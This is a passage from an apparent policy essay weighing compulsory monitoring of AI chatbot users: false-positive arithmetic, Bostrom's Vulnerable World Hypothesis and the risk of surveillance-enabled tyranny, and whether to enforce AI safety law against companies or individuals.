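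If the software's mistakes are independent from year to year, it will flag almost 100,000 innocent people at least once over ten years. If it keeps flagging the same nurses and security researchers, fewer people will suffer, but they will suffer repeatedly.

The ratio changes sharply with the accuracy of the software and the number of dangerous users who leave.

| Situation | Dangerous users flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per dangerous user |
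|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 dangerous users stay | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| 50 leave for an unmonitored model | 45 | 10,000 | 222 |
| 95 leave | 4.5 on average | 10,000 | about 2,200 |
| All 100 stay, and the software wrongly flags only 1 innocent user in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends partly on what happens after a flag. If a trained reviewer reads the relevant conversations and each innocent person loses the equivalent of an hour, innocent people lose 111 hours for each dangerous user flagged. If the company suspends everyone flagged and each innocent person loses 40 hours of work, the total is about 4,400 hours. If the police put everyone flagged in jail for a year, innocent people would spend 111 years in jail for each dangerous user flagged.

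A flag should therefore lead only to another check. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people flagged and recognise 90% of the dangerous ones. That leaves about 100 innocent people and 81 dangerous ones, so about 45% of the people still under suspicion are dangerous. This might be enough for the police to ask a judge for a warrant, but it isn't enough to punish anyone. At half an hour per person, the review would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time staff, so a company could hardly claim that it is too expensive.

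The size of the harm matters just as much. If each of the hundred had a 1-in-100 chance of killing 1,000 people, stopping 81 of them would save 810 lives on average. If each planned to steal $10,000, stopping 81 would save $810,000, or about eight cents for each of the ten million people monitored. That is too little to justify the state compelling them to hand over their private conversations.

A government would also have to compare the law with milder options. Suppose filters that check messages without storing them would already stop 60 of the hundred dangerous users. The compulsory programme would then catch between 30 and 40 more, depending on how many of the ten it misses would already be stopped by the filters. It would flag at least 250 innocent people for each additional dangerous user it caught. The government could also offer an alternative, as COVID certificates did by letting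 people take a test instead of a vaccine. Users who refused storage could keep using a model that was no help with attacks, and only people who wanted the dangerous capabilities would have to accept monitoring. If this stopped nearly as many attacks, compelling everyone else would be unjustified.

Nobody can predict how many attackers would leave or how often the software would be wrong. The companies could learn a good deal from a trial on volunteers' accounts, with hired testers posing as attackers and some of them trying to avoid detection. Making the programme compulsory without such a trial would be like making a vaccine compulsory before testing it. After the trial, independent reviewers would need access to the errors and the power to stop the programme, and the law should expire unless parliament renews it.

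A compulsory programme could be justified if the danger was deadly, the programme caught most attackers, milder measures had failed, and a wrong flag led only to a brief, confidential review. It would not be justified if most of the hundred could download another model. Such evasion is also the problem most likely to tempt governments into wider surveillance, since they could try to block each way around the programme by monitoring something else.

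### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far enforcement might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for ever or removed those materials from everyday life. Even if only one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, that would have been too many for civilisation to survive, and the threat of punishment wouldn't have deterred those who didn't mind dying.

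The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes or solve problems that require states to cooperate, and people have widely differing motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

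If one person could cause such a disaster, punishing people afterwards would be too late. States would need what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global economic output.

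Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons were easy to make and had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio is close to the 111 innocent people whom the monitoring software flags for each dangerous user. He is predicting what frightened people would accept, not showing that it would be right. But the example makes it hard to insist that no danger could justify such a policy, if the alternative really were losing more cities.

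Waiting for proof is risky because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, whereas somebody could publish a dangerous method at any time. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused until they are needed. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use the system that way.

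### The risk of lasting tyranny

A government with Bostrom's panopticon could find its opponents before they organised. People were able to overthrow many oppressive governments because the police couldn't watch everyone, so a tyranny with this technology might last far longer than earlier ones. Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government with it could be worse still, because no freer country would be left to escape to or learn from.

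He replies that good design could reduce the danger. For example, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could search the records, and officials might see only what they needed. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent a government from building a much worse one in a panic. These safeguards would help, but a government that controlled the police might be able to replace the members of the independent bodies with its friends. Singapore's police gained access to TraceTogether data, which shows, on a much smaller scale, that even a well-run government can find new uses for records it already has.

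Surveillance might also produce the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation, so expanding police powers could make the danger worse. His example is Ye Wenjie, a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

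A novel isn't evidence of how often repression makes people dangerous, but the effect could cancel the benefit of monitoring. If monitoring catches 90% of 100 dangerous people, ten escape. If repression increased their number to 1,000, a hundred would escape, as many as there were before the monitoring began. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online critique, also argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But a few would be enough if one person could do it alone, so this objection is strongest against dangers that require many skilled people.

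Bostrom says that the hypothesis provides a reason in favour of stronger policing, but he leaves open whether the case for surveillance outweighs these objections. The reason he gives supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, not the use of AI records against tax cheats, protesters or people who share an account. A danger that might exist one day doesn't justify the panopticon now, especially while more limited measures remain untried.

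Bostrom suggests starting with such measures. For instance, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could allow a small number of closely monitored companies to provide DNA as a service. Scientists could still do their research, and governments wouldn't have to put cameras in their homes.

### Enforcing against companies or individuals

AI safety laws can likewise begin with companies, as most existing ones do. Inspecting the six companies that could build a dangerous model is far easier than watching ten million users. Companies also create much of the risk, profit from it and already keep detailed records. Inspecting a training run may reveal trade secrets, but it doesn't usually reveal private facts about people, such as an illness or a fear of a husband. The assurance argument is also strongest for companies.

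Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. If a company could gain $1 billion by secretly ignoring a halt and had a 50% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $2 billion to remove the incentive. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial by comparison. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a maximum of $10 million a day, so a single violation would have to continue for 200 days to reach $2 billion. A power to shut down the computers would work faster, and Juvshik includes it among the measures that strict enforcement would need. Companies should have a right to a prompt hearing if this power is used, because a mistaken shutdown could cause enormous losses.

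Rules enforced against companies can also burden individuals. A company that faces heavy fines for misuse may demand passports from all its users or suspend anyone who asks a sensitive question. A law should therefore limit what companies can demand of users in order to comply with it, and those demands should meet the same tests as a duty imposed directly on users. Otherwise a government could avoid the tests by having companies impose the requirements instead.

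Companies can't control what people do with models they have downloaded. The law can reasonably forbid someone to strip such a model's safeguards and publish a version that he knows will help people build weapons. Mill's harm principle covers this case without appeal to fair shares or joint work. The state could enforce this ban by investigating publications and complaints, without monitoring everybody who owns a computer.

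To justify going further, a government should have evidence that serious attacks are still happening despite rules for companies already in force. It should also know how the attackers carried them out. If they used stolen accounts on a commercial model, better account security may be enough. If they trained models on large, privately owned clusters of chips, the government could require the owners to register those clusters, as the draft treaty proposes for anything above 16 H100s. This would affect perhaps a few thousand serious builders, but not ordinary users.

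A government would have a case for compelling ordinary users to accept monitoring only if attackers mostly looked like ordinary users and nothing narrower could find them. It would also need trial results showing that monitoring caught attackers before they acted, that few of them could avoid it, and that it wrongly flagged few other people. A single frightening incident would not establish this. For example, if a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack that he could have planned with a library book, reading everyone's conversations would probably not have prevented it.
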